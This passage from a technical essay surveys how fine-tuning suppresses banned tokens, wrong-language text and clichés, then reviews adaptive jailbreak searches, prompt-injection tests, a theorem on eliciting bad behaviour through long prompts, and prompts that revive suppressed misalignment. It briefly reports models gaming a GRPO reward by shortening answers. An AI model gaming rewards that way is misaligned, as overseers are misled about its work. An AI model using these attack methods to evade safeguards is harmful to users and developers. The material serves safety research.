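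If a violation has a reward of −*c* and any other answer has a reward of 0, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds of a violation by *e*^(−*c*/β). A reference model that breaks the ban in 5% of its answers has odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. With a penalty of 5, the odds at the optimum are about 2.4×10⁻⁶ for β = 0.5 and about 10⁻²³ for β = 0.1. A larger penalty or a smaller β lowers the odds further, but for any positive β they reach zero only if the penalty is infinite. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of shift in the odds for tasks with a reward of 0 or 1.

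The factor is the same for every prompt, so the prompts that most encourage violations remain the worst ones. Suppose the reference model violates the ban 99% of the time on some prompt, which is odds of 99 to 1. With the same penalty and β = 0.5, the optimal model still violates it in about 0.45% of answers, nearly 2,000 times its rate on a prompt where the reference model's violation rate was 5%.

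The direction of the KL divergence also affects how far the probability falls. The objective above uses the "reverse" KL divergence, which averages over the new model's answers. The "forward" version averages over the reference model's answers, so it becomes very large if the new model almost never writes something that the reference model often writes. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the optimum for both. Under the forward version, once the penalty is large, the probability of a violation falls only in inverse proportion to it. With the same 5% starting rate, penalty of 5 and β = 0.5, the optimal model still violates the ban in about 0.46% of answers.

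These optima are the best that the objective allows, but training may stop far short of them. For the reverse version, if *p* is the violation rate on a prompt and *d* is the drop in its log-odds from the reference model, the push on the log-odds is

$$p(1-p)\,(c-\beta d)$$

The second factor becomes zero at the optimum, when *d* = *c*/β. The first factor makes the push weak long before that, as in unlikelihood training. With β = 0.1, gradient descent at the 1/*t* rate would need an impractical number of steps to reach odds of 10⁻²³. Matrenok and colleagues note that some recent methods drop the KL penalty, which removes the term β*d* but leaves the factor *p*.

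### When violations are too rare to sample

Reinforcement learning usually estimates the gradient, which is an average over the model's possible answers, from a batch of answers the model has just written. A violation contributes directly to the estimate only if it appears in that batch. As violations become rare, most batches contain none, and an occasional batch contains one that pushes the forbidden token's probability down strongly.

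*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used training batches of 128 answers. If 1% of answers contained a violation, about 28% of such batches would contain none. At 0.1%, about 88% would contain none. At one in a million, there would be an 88% chance that a thousand batches contained no violation. In a run without violations, the penalty would have no direct effect, however large it was.

GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, compares a group of answers to the same prompt. Huo and colleagues restate its objective for right-or-wrong rewards in a form proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers in a group obey the ban, they get the same reward, so the standard deviation is zero and the group provides no training signal. If 1% of answers violate the ban, this happens in about 92% of groups.

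Unlikelihood training has the same limit when it uses the model's own writing. In one version, Welleck and colleagues had the model continue a passage and then penalised the repeated phrases in the result. This substantially reduced repetition in fewer than 1,500 updates, but examples of repetition were easy to find. Under greedy decoding, 43% of their ordinary model's short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

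A developer who bans a token can avoid the sampling problem by calculating the token's probability, *p*, at every position. The downward push is still tiny when *p* is tiny, but it doesn't depend on whether the model samples the token. Developers can't calculate the probability of a banned meaning this way, so they have to find violations by other means, such as sampling far more answers and training on the ones that break the ban.

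The penalty also doesn't keep violations rare once they stop appearing in the training batches. If training for another goal makes them more likely again, the penalty has no direct effect until they are common enough to reappear.

### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever the forbidden token loses goes to other tokens. In supervised training, the training text provides the replacement. In the reverse-KL optimum, allowed answers with equal rewards keep their relative proportions. But when training only pushes a token down, much of its probability can go to the token that was already most likely.

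To see why, suppose a training step directly lowers log *p* for the forbidden token. With a step of size 1, the token's logit falls by 1 − *p*, and every other logit rises by that token's own probability. The likeliest token therefore gets the biggest increase. The table shows the effect on a dash that is already rare, using an exaggerated step size:

| Token | Before | After lowering log *p* directly | After an unlikelihood step |
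|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 70% | 79.9% | 70% |
| Full stop | 20% | 13.8% | 20% |
| Colon | 9.99% | 6.3% | 9.99% |
| Dash | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.01% |

The dash's probability was already near zero, but the comma still gained about ten percentage points, nearly all from the full stop and the colon. The unlikelihood step changes almost nothing here because its gradient is the direct step's gradient multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about 0.0001 for this dash. This factor shrinks as *p* falls, which slows unlikelihood training but also limits its effect on the other tokens.

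Ren calls this shift towards the likeliest token the squeezing effect. In a simplified model that trains only the output layer, he shows that one such step always lowers the penalised token's probability and raises that of the likeliest other token. Tokens with low probabilities tend to become even less likely. The effect is stronger when the penalised token is already unlikely or the distribution is already concentrated on a few tokens.

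DPO directly lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer, log π(*y*⁻), and raises that of the preferred answer, log π(*y*⁺). If the two answers differ only in their last token, the side effects on all the other tokens cancel exactly. In longer answers they don't, because the two answers have different contexts after the first difference. Ren tested this with a toy model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before. Training on positive examples alone flattened its predictions, while adding an equal number of negative examples concentrated them.

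The same thing happens in small language models. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured how DPO changed log-probabilities in Pythia-410M. The log-probability of rejected answers fell by 26.35, but that of preferred answers also fell by 11.90, which makes them about 150,000 times less likely. Unrelated answers fell by 27.55, even more than the rejected ones. Only the model's top choices rose, by 5.85. The margin between preferred and rejected answers grew by 14.45, so a developer who watched only the margin would have thought training was going well.

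Mouiche and Bahi propose a gate that weakens the push on a rejected answer once its probability is low. In one version, the log-probability of preferred answers rose by 1.17 and that of unrelated answers fell by only 1.42. But the margin between preferred and rejected answers grew by just 8.48, which implies that rejected answers fell by about 7.3 instead of 26.35. This is probably a good tradeoff for ordinary preference training, but it is a clear drawback for a ban, because the gate protects other text by stopping the suppression early. The forbidden answers become about 1,500 times less likely instead of hundreds of billions of times.

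Another remedy is to train the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are less rare when DPO begins. In Ren's test, this reduced the squeezing, and ChatGPT preferred the resulting answers to those from the usual procedure in up to 69% of comparisons. In Mouiche and Bahi's test, preferred answers still fell by 12.20, slightly more than under plain DPO, although unrelated answers fell less. The remedy would also be an odd way to enforce a ban, since it would first train the model to produce the forbidden output.

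Huo and colleagues argue that squeezing also occurs in reinforcement learning, even though it penalises answers that the model has just written, which are less likely to be extremely rare. When they trained a mathematics model with GRPO, the share of problems that it solved at least once in 128 attempts didn't rise steadily. They attribute this to probability collecting on a few solutions. This evidence is indirect, since other causes could also reduce the variety of a model's answers.

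A ban can fail if the likeliest alternative to the penalised token is another form of the forbidden output. If a developer penalises only the dash token with a space attached, and the plain dash is the next most likely token, much of the probability will go to the plain dash. The penalised token would appear less often, but readers would see almost as many dashes as before. A developer can reduce this risk by penalising all the known variants together, or by training on text that shows which punctuation to use instead.

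## How far fine-tuning suppresses a class on ordinary prompts

The training signal against forbidden output weakens as that output becomes rarer, so only experiments can show how low the violation rate gets. Researchers have mostly tested words in the wrong language and phrases that models overuse. On ordinary prompts, meaning those not written to elicit forbidden output, fine-tuning reduced the violation rate by amounts ranging from less than 20% to about 99%.

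### Keeping a model in Korean

Multilingual models sometimes write a word, a sentence or a whole answer in a language the user didn't ask for, which is called language confusion. In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) used ORPO to keep two small models writing in Korean. Each of the roughly 10,000 training examples had a Korean prompt, a preferred answer entirely in Korean and a rejected answer entirely in English. The models then answered 1,000 prompts, three times each, at several temperatures. The decoder divides the logits by the temperature before softmax, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen.

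At a temperature of 1.2, training raised the share of answers with more than 90% of their words in Korean from 7.5% to 99.0% for OLMo2-7B and from 81.4% to 100% for SmolLM2-1.7B. At 0.7, OLMo2-7B's share rose from 96.3% to 99.8%.

This measure allows some foreign words. A native speaker chose the 90% threshold after reading samples, because good Korean text often contains loanwords and names. One sample answer that uses the English word "paradigm" scores exactly 90%. The average share of Korean words is more informative for a developer who wants no foreign words. At a temperature of 1.2, OLMo2 wrote 99.62% of its words in Korean after ORPO, so about one word in 260 was foreign. If those words were spread evenly, about a third of 100-word answers would contain at least one.

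Lee and colleagues' comparison gives little support to their suspicion that models mix languages because ordinary training never explicitly penalises it. Supervised training on Korean answers, with no such penalty, brought OLMo2 to 99.1% at the highest temperature, matching ORPO, while DPO reached 94.4%. ORPO widened the gap between the probabilities of pure and mixed text, but this did not improve the models' answers.

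Fine-tuning looks less effective under stricter tests. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) use a benchmark in which a single line or word in the wrong language makes an answer fail. They fine-tuned the base version of Cohere's Command R on English and multilingual data. The share of answers with every line in the right language rose from 86.2% to 98.9%, but among those answers, the share without a stray foreign word fell from 98.7% to 93.4%. The English data may have caused this drop, since training on English alone lowered that share further, to 90.9%.

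Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, tried ORPO on two larger models, using translations that should contain no Latin letters. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO worked about as well as their own decoding filter, which cut the share of translations with Latin letters from 8.4% to 2.9%. On Qwen3-8B, it did much worse than the filter. ORPO also lowered accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test, from 61.4% to 57.3% for Qwen and from 46.1% to 43.2% for Llama. Lee and colleagues had found no significant loss on a Korean quiz, but they left out harder reasoning tests.

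### Training only at the first wrong token

ORPO and DPO compare whole answers, so they also push down the perfectly good words around a mistake. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, avoid this by training only at the point where the mistake begins:

1. The model answers a training prompt. If the answer stays in the right language, the program discards it.
2. Otherwise, the program finds the first wrong-language token and lists the 16 most probable tokens at that position.
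3. The model continues from each of the 16 with three more tokens. One character may span several tokens, so a token's script may be unclear until the character is complete.
4. The program rewards each candidate according to whether the resulting text contains the wrong language.
5. It updates the weights using only these 16 candidates, with a KL penalty.

The size of each push also depends on the candidate's current probability. If candidate *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and reward *R<sub>i</sub>*, and μ is the average reward weighted by probability, its push is

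$$A_i = \frac{p_i(R_i-\mu)}{\sum_j |p_j(R_j-\mu)|}$$

Suppose the only candidates are a wrong-language token with a probability of 50% and two correct tokens with probabilities of 30% and 20%. The pushes are then −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. The correct tokens gain in proportion to their existing probabilities, which helps preserve the model's normal choice of words.

The downward pushes always add up to one half, however rare the wrong-language tokens are. So the pressure at a given position doesn't fade, whereas in unlikelihood training it does. But updates become rarer as the model makes fewer mistakes, as in other reinforcement learning.

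Choo and colleagues trained four models (4 to 8 billion parameters) in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, using more than 60,000 prompts per language. They allowed English words in one setting and counted them as violations in the other. The table gives averages over the four models and four languages. The pass rate is the share of answers without a violation, and accuracy is the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

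| Method | Pass rate, English allowed | Accuracy | Pass rate, English banned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 96.68% | 58.35% | 63.27% | 58.24% |
| Supervised | 99.14% | 50.71% | 47.20% | 50.71% |
| DPO | 98.31% | 55.94% | 72.73% | 54.60% |
| ORPO | 97.27% | 55.12% | 69.75% | 54.61% |
| TLPO | 99.19% | 58.08% | 77.59% | 56.17% |

When English was allowed, supervised training suppressed the wrong languages almost as well as TLPO but lowered accuracy by more than seven points. TLPO's main advantage is therefore that it reduces accuracy less. When English was banned, more than a fifth of answers still failed after TLPO, even though the detector ignored capitalised words, units and some other exceptions.

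Supervised training made the model worse at avoiding English in Choo and colleagues' experiment, although it worked in Lee and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is that Choo and colleagues' model learned to imitate answers containing English. They describe filtering the prompts for foreign characters but not the answers, whereas Lee and colleagues kept only answers written entirely in Korean.

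Choo and colleagues also tried GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a clean answer and −1 for a faulty one. Answers became much shorter in two of the four models and about a quarter shorter in another. Shorter answers have fewer chances to include a fault, so the models could earn more reward by writing less. The team therefore left GRPO out of its main comparison.

### Overused phrases

*Antislop*, by Paech and colleagues, covers a more varied class. They compared 2,000 stories from each model with human writing and listed the words and phrases the model used far too often. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. The researchers then tried to remove up to 8,000 such patterns, both in the decoder and by fine-tuning.

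When a listed pattern appears, the Antislop sampler goes back to the pattern's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10<sup>−10*s*</sup>, and samples again. The strength *s* runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (effectively a complete ban). Before resampling, a min-p cut-off discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability.

With a weaker ban, a word can still appear where it is needed. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to "Tapestry" as the next token and 0.0005 to "Mural". At a ban strength of 0.2, the sampler lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" has only about 5% of that probability, so a cut-off at 10% of the most likely token's probability removes "Mural" and keeps "Tapestry".

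At full strength, the sampler removed every listed pattern without lowering the quality of the writing. But output per second fell by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, because the model kept going back to rewrite. Banning each pattern's first token, like the "cat" in "catatonic", avoids the rewriting. With 8,000 patterns, however, token banning cut the quality score from about 68 to 28 out of 100, and the text became repetitive, misspelt and incoherent.

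To avoid the slowdown, Paech and colleagues used the sampler's corrections as training data for their method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). Each example contains an unfinished story, the token that would start a banned pattern, and several plausible alternatives. If the story stops at "Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

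For each alternative *c*, let Δ<sub>*c*</sub> be its logit minus that of the rejected token. The main part of the loss is

$$L = \frac{\sum_c w_c\log(1+e^{m-\Delta_c})}{\sum_c w_c}$$

The weight *w<sub>c</sub>* is 1 while the rejected token scores higher than the alternative, shrinks as the alternative's lead grows, and reaches 0 once that lead equals the margin *m*. Two further terms penalise changes to the logits. They allow some change for the rejected token and its alternatives but keep the logits of all other tokens close to their original values.

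The margin limits how far training suppresses the rejected token. At the default of 2, training stops favouring an alternative once it is about 7.4 (*e*²) times as likely as the rejected token. If four alternatives each had that lead, and no other token had any probability, the rejected token would still come up about 3% of the time.

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma with FTPO and with DPO on the same examples, then tested both versions on 1,000 new prompts from the same collection. Suppression is how much less often the listed patterns appeared after training. GPT-5 scored the writing quality, and vocabulary diversity is scaled so that the original model scores 100.

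| Method | Patterns banned | Suppression | Writing quality | Vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO clearly did better, but even its best result left about 8% of the occurrences. On Llama 3.3 70B, it removed just 66% of them. The researchers had trained only that model's output layer, because the model tended to repeat itself after this kind of training.

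Stronger suppression made the text worse. Raising the margin from 2 to 16, which in effect switched it off, increased suppression from 84.5% to 98.2%, but Gemma's quality score dropped to 19.6 and the model began repeating single words. A stronger penalty on changes to the rejected token and its alternatives raised the quality score to 69.7 but lowered suppression to 55.9%.

Paech and colleagues also asked for stories that used a banned phrase exactly three times. They wanted the phrase to appear when requested, and report that their methods can allow this while still suppressing at least 90% of occurrences in normal writing. Allowing a cliché on request is sensible, but the same exception would be a serious flaw in a ban on dangerous instructions.

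### Em dashes before and after training

Most of the evidence on punctuation comes from comparing finished models. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version Meta trained further to follow instructions. The base model wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000. The instruction-trained model wrote none in 9,241 words, and it didn't use double hyphens instead.

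OpenAI's models also used fewer dashes in a later generation, with 10.62 per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1 and 1.43 in GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from only ten essays, and a second run gave 11.51 and 0.75. Freeburg attributes such differences to the later stages of training. That is reasonable for the two Llama versions, which share a base model, but it is a guess for OpenAI's models, which may differ in many other ways.

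### Why some classes come closer to zero

Wrong-language text ended up rare largely because it was rare to begin with. With English allowed, TLPO cut the share of faulty answers by 76%, from 3.32% to 0.81%. FTPO cut Gemma's overused phrases by a larger proportion.

The size of the class may matter too. In a direct test, FTPO's suppression fell from 92% to 83% as the list grew from 2,000 to 8,000 patterns, but DPO's barely changed. Fine-tuned models have kept a ban on a single word, "purple", when answering ordinary questions. The number of tokens seems less important. Qwen3's vocabulary has 27,658 Chinese and Japanese tokens, by Zhang and colleagues' count, but training on a few wrong-language tokens can affect many others. When Choo and colleagues updated a model on eight candidate tokens, three of them in the wrong language, other wrong-language tokens also became less likely. They suspect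 that parts of the model are specific to a language, so suppressing some of that language's tokens weakens the rest. Thousands of unrelated clichés probably have less in common and need more separate examples, but none of these studies tested that.

Strongly preferred tokens also seem likely to be harder to remove. The FTPO experiments show that larger changes to the logits do more damage, but none of these studies varied the initial preference while keeping everything else the same. The available evidence is mixed. Marchisio and colleagues found that Command R tended to switch languages where many tokens had similar probabilities, although they looked at only nine switches. In Qwen3-8B, the wrong-language token was already the most probable at 57% of the points where Zhang and colleagues found a risk of confusion. A correct token was nearly always among the top three, so training had a good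 alternative to promote. Freeburg's results for written instructions suggest that frequency alone is a poor guide to how hard a token is to suppress. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3 both used between eight and nine dashes per 1,000 words, but when told to use none, Claude stopped and DeepSeek still used 1.57 per 1,000.

A token class should be easier to ban when its tokens have good substitutes. A comma can often replace a dash, and "Nadia" can replace "Elara", but a technical term may have no common equivalent in Korean. This is an inference, since the FTPO study trained only on examples with plausible alternatives and can't show how well the method works without them.

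Choo and colleagues partly tested how a token class's legitimate uses affect suppression by running the same models and methods with English allowed and with English banned. When English was also banned, TLPO reduced faulty answers by 39% rather than 76%, and accuracy fell by about two points rather than 0.3. They attribute the lost accuracy to the models' reliance on English for knowledge and reasoning. But the wider ban also covered more tokens, left fewer substitutes and was violated more often before fine-tuning, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause.

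Legitimate uses are even harder to separate when the right language depends on the prompt. *OLA* (2026) tested prompts that mix two languages, where no script is always wrong. After DPO on 1,079 pairs of answers, the share of answers in the right language rose from 54.27% to 62.11% for English prompts containing Korean words. For English prompts containing Chinese, which the training data didn't include, it rose from 32.47% to 47.97%. The small training set may partly explain why so many answers were still in the wrong language.

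## What happens when prompts are chosen to break the ban

The violation rates reported so far come from prompts that were not designed to elicit the forbidden output. To estimate the rate on the worst prompt, researchers use adaptive tests, in which the tester chooses prompts based on how the model was trained.

### The Purple Problem

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) studies one of the simplest possible bans, in which the model must never output the word "purple", with or without a capital P. When a model breaks a ban on harmful text, the cause may be poor training or a poor definition of harm. Here the definition is clear, so any failure comes from enforcement.

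The researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", on 17 topics. They used 2,841 for training, 426 for validation and 285 for testing. They started from three 7-billion-parameter chat models, which avoided the word on only 11% to 15% of the test questions. They trained each model with DPO on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer left the word out. Afterwards all three models avoided the word on all 285 test questions, and their answers still made sense. When asked what colour red and blue make, one replied that it was "intermediate between the two". PPO, with a reward of 5 for an answer without the word and 0 for any other, did slightly worse, and its models avoided the word on 91% to 100% of the questions.

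The researchers next used full access to the weights to search for text that, when added to the end of a question, would make the models say "purple". With this text added, the DPO models avoided the word on at most 3.5% of the questions.

The researchers then tried adversarial training, which means training the model on the attacks themselves. They put ten of these additions into half of the training prompts and continued with DPO. With new additions that the same search had found against the earlier models, all three models now avoided the word on every question. But when the researchers ran the search again on the newly trained models, the protection mostly disappeared. The table shows the share of answers without "purple":

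| Model | Training | Ordinary questions | Text optimised against the DPO model | Text optimised against the adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | DPO | 100% | 1.1% | – |
| Llama-IT | Adversarial | 100% | 100% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | DPO | 100% | 3.5% | – |
| Vicuna | Adversarial | 99.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-2-chat | DPO | 100% | 0% | – |
| Llama-2-chat | Adversarial | 100% | 100% | 7.7% |

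Training did make the ban harder to break. Before any training against the word, a search for added text that would break Llama-IT's ban needed only 20 tokens. After DPO it needed at least 100 tokens, and after adversarial training it needed 300 tokens and 23 times as many steps as before training. Llama-2-chat was also surprisingly resistant as long as the prompt kept the conversation format used in training. The 7.7% in the table comes from a search without that format. A company that controls how prompts reach its model could rule out such prompts.

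Three defences that acted on the prompt instead of the weights were also unreliable. When the tests took these defences into account, the models avoided the word on between 0% and 37.5% of questions. Kim and colleagues concluded that only filtering the output was robust. They measured filtering on a toxicity benchmark, but filtering for a fixed string hardly needs an experiment, because a program that searches every finished answer and withholds any that contains "purple" works equally well whatever the prompt was.

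### Robust fine-tuning since 2024

The Purple Problem tested small models from 2023 and one simple kind of adversarial training. Newer training methods have done better on some models. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared two of these methods on five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Both methods train the model to treat a plain request and a disguised version of it alike.

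One method, BCT, trains the model to give the disguised prompt the answer that the original model gave to the plain one. The other, ACT, works on the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. It minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\left\|h_\theta(\text{disguised})_{\ell,t}-h_0(\text{plain})_{\ell,t}\right\|^2$$

where *h*<sub>0</sub> comes from the original model, *h<sub>θ</sub>* from the model in training, and ℓ runs over the layers. The positions *t* are the last few tokens that both prompts share, usually about six, just before the answer begins. If training succeeds, the model starts its answer in nearly the same state for both prompts, so a model that refuses the plain request should refuse the disguised one too.

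Shah and colleagues tested both methods against a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack each defended model. When the attacker disguised harmful requests, it succeeded almost every time against the undefended models. ACT reduced its success rate to nearly zero on three of the five models. BCT also helped, but much less reliably. ACT needed only about 100 pairs of prompts and 100 harmless ones, and it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by a few points.

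The results were worse for prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in material that the model has to process. The benchmark for the adaptive test resembles the Purple Problem in that it counts an attack as successful if the answer begins with any form of the word "Hacked". On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the attacker succeeded 37.0% of the time against ACT and 57.4% against BCT. On a separate benchmark with fixed attacks, the success rate was 29.6% against ACT and only 4.4% against BCT, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have picked the method that did worse under adaptive attack. Neither method was effective on a small Gemma model.

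If one attacker's success rate is near zero, that is strong evidence that the model will resist attackers of similar skill, but another kind of search may still succeed. The purple-trained models also had a perfect record against the old additions. Some evidence suggests that protection can extend beyond the attacks used in training. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) argues from theory and experiments that training against short additions also helps against long ones, which would mean adversarial training needs much less compute.

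Work on other defences also supports adaptive testing. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested training-free defences on two models. With ten attempts, the attacker's success rate was 8 to 40 percentage points higher than on a fixed benchmark. Their best defence checked every response before release, yet an adaptive attacker beat it on up to 45.0% of harmful behaviours. Unlike a search for "purple", a check for harm can misjudge a response. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) also found some harmful output left in every setting it tested, across several model families and training methods. Its labels came from simple rules, and it does not treat the measured rates as firm lower bounds.

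### A theorem about long prompts

These experiments leave open whether better training could eventually stop every attack. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions it can't, as long as the unwanted behaviour keeps any probability at all. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and measure a model by the average score of the next sentence it writes. The theorem has three premises:

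1. **The model is a mixture.** Its probability for any text *s* is a weighted average of two models, one badly behaved and one well behaved: *P*(*s*) = α*P*₋(*s*) + (1 − α)*P*₊(*s*). The weight α of the bad component may be tiny but is above zero.
2. **The components stay distinguishable.** In text drawn from the bad component, each new sentence is more likely under that component than under the good one. The logarithm of the ratio is on average more than some β > 0, however long the text already is.
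3. **The bad component stays bad.** After every possible prompt, its average score is at most γ, a negative number.

Here α and β are unrelated to the entmax and DPO settings with the same names.

The proof relies on how a mixture responds to a prompt. The model's answer is again a weighted average of the two components' answers, but the prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component against the good one become

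$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt that is much more typical of the bad component than of the good one shifts weight towards the bad one. Each sentence drawn from the bad component multiplies that component's odds by about *e*<sup>β</sup>, so the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, even if the starting weight α is tiny.

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence multiplies the bad component's odds by *e*, so β = 1. After seven sentences, the bad component has a weight of about 0.1%. After 14 sentences the odds are roughly even, and after 18 the bad component has more than 98% of the weight. If α were a thousand times smaller, reaching the same weights would take only about seven more sentences.

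The theorem concludes that for any ε > 0 some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and that this prompt needs no more than

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences. For α of one in a million, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 18.

Wolf and colleagues extended the result to some common safeguards, sometimes with extra assumptions. If the developer puts a fixed instruction to behave well before every prompt, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to its length. If the system writes *n* answers and shows only the best, the attacker needs log(*n*)/β more sentences, or about seven for 1,000 answers when β = 1. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies shift the odds back towards the good component, so the attacker must write more in total than in a single prompt.

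### Whether the premises hold

A positive probability doesn't imply the three premises. The paper's abstract applies the result, within its framework, to any behaviour with a "finite probability", which might seem to cover every token under softmax. But a model could use a forbidden word in one sentence out of a billion, at random, whatever the text before it. The word would always have a positive probability, yet no prompt could make it more likely. If this model contained a component of weight α > 0 that used the word in every sentence, the probability of *n* sentences in a row containing the word would be at least α for every *n*. That probability is 10<sup>−9*n*</sup>, which eventually falls below any positive α. A similar argument rules out a component that uses the word in most sentences.

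No real model ignores its prompt like this, so the question is how closely real models resemble mixtures. Wolf and colleagues argue that a model trained on many sources, some polite and some toxic, is naturally a mixture of the kinds of text in those sources. They also found that Meta's LLaMA models represent well-behaved and badly behaved sentences in separate clusters. This makes the first premise plausible, but it is weaker evidence that the bad component stays bad after every prompt.

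They also tested the theory's predictions on Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had already trained to behave well. They couldn't extract a bad component from it, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used that as a stand-in. When they gave the chat model prompts written by this copy, it began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to what the fitted formula predicts. Across the behaviours they tried, they estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30, which puts α between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹³, and β at 5 to 20. These estimates assume the mixture model is right. A model that continues in the style of its prompt could produce a similar curve without containing separate components.

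In a side result, Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before safety training. This suggests that fine-tuning may help less than the fall in α implies, though they leave it as a conjecture. If training cuts α from 1% to one in ten billion but also makes β five times larger, log(1/α)/β stays the same, so the attacker needs about as many sentences as before to reach even odds.

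Under the theorem, limiting prompt length gives some protection. With α at one in a million and β = 1, a ten-sentence prompt of average strength raises the bad component's weight to only about 2%. But a developer who allows 500 sentences would need an α of around 10⁻²¹⁹ for the same protection, and at β = 20, two sentences could give the bad component most of the weight even with an α of 10⁻¹³. The limit therefore helps mainly in products that accept short inputs, such as a search box.

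Fine-tuning could also make one of the theorem's premises false. ACT, for example, trains a model to start from the same internal state whether or not a request is disguised, so that the disguise no longer affects the answer. If a method did this for every prompt, the weights would no longer shift as the proof requires. ACT's results fit this idea on some models, but they cover only one type of attacker. The theorem is best read as explaining why a behaviour that is rare on average can still be easy to trigger, not as proving that every fine-tuned model must fail.

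### Removed or bypassed

Whether a prompt can bring back a behaviour also depends on whether fine-tuning removed the mechanism that produces it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for such a mechanism in GPT-2 medium, a small language model, before and after training it with DPO to write less toxic text.

Each of the model's 24 layers contains 4,096 units. Each unit has a "key" vector, which determines what activates it, and a "value" vector, which it adds to the model's hidden state when active. Some value vectors make insults and swear words more likely. After training on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, the model's average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But its weights, including the toxic value vectors, had barely changed. Many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the hidden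 state so that it activated the toxic units less.

After DPO, Lee and colleagues amplified the keys of just seven toxic units. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, while the quality of the text stayed the same. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic behaviour without removing it. The test shows that the model could still produce toxic text, but it doesn't show that a prompt could have the same effect, because amplifying the keys required access to the weights.

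*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) corrected part of this account, using GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Setting only the 256 most toxic units in each original model to their activity after DPO reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the fall in toxicity. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the units, some of which made toxic text less likely while others promoted the opposite of toxic text. A developer therefore can't expect to remove the behaviour by deleting a few units. The value vectors still barely changed, which supports the view that DPO leaves the original mechanism for producing toxic text in place.

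### Prompts that bring a behaviour back

In two studies from 2026, prompts alone brought back suppressed behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines models fine-tuned to write insecure code, which are known to also start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Developers can try to prevent this by mixing harmless conversations into the training data, which works very well on standard questions. With up to 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

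The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer like code. With only 20% insecure code in the training mix, GPT-4o now gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations also passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the code data. In another experiment the harmful examples were recipes with fish, and the trigger was any mention of the sea. One model gave no harmful answers to a question about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the trip was for fishing.

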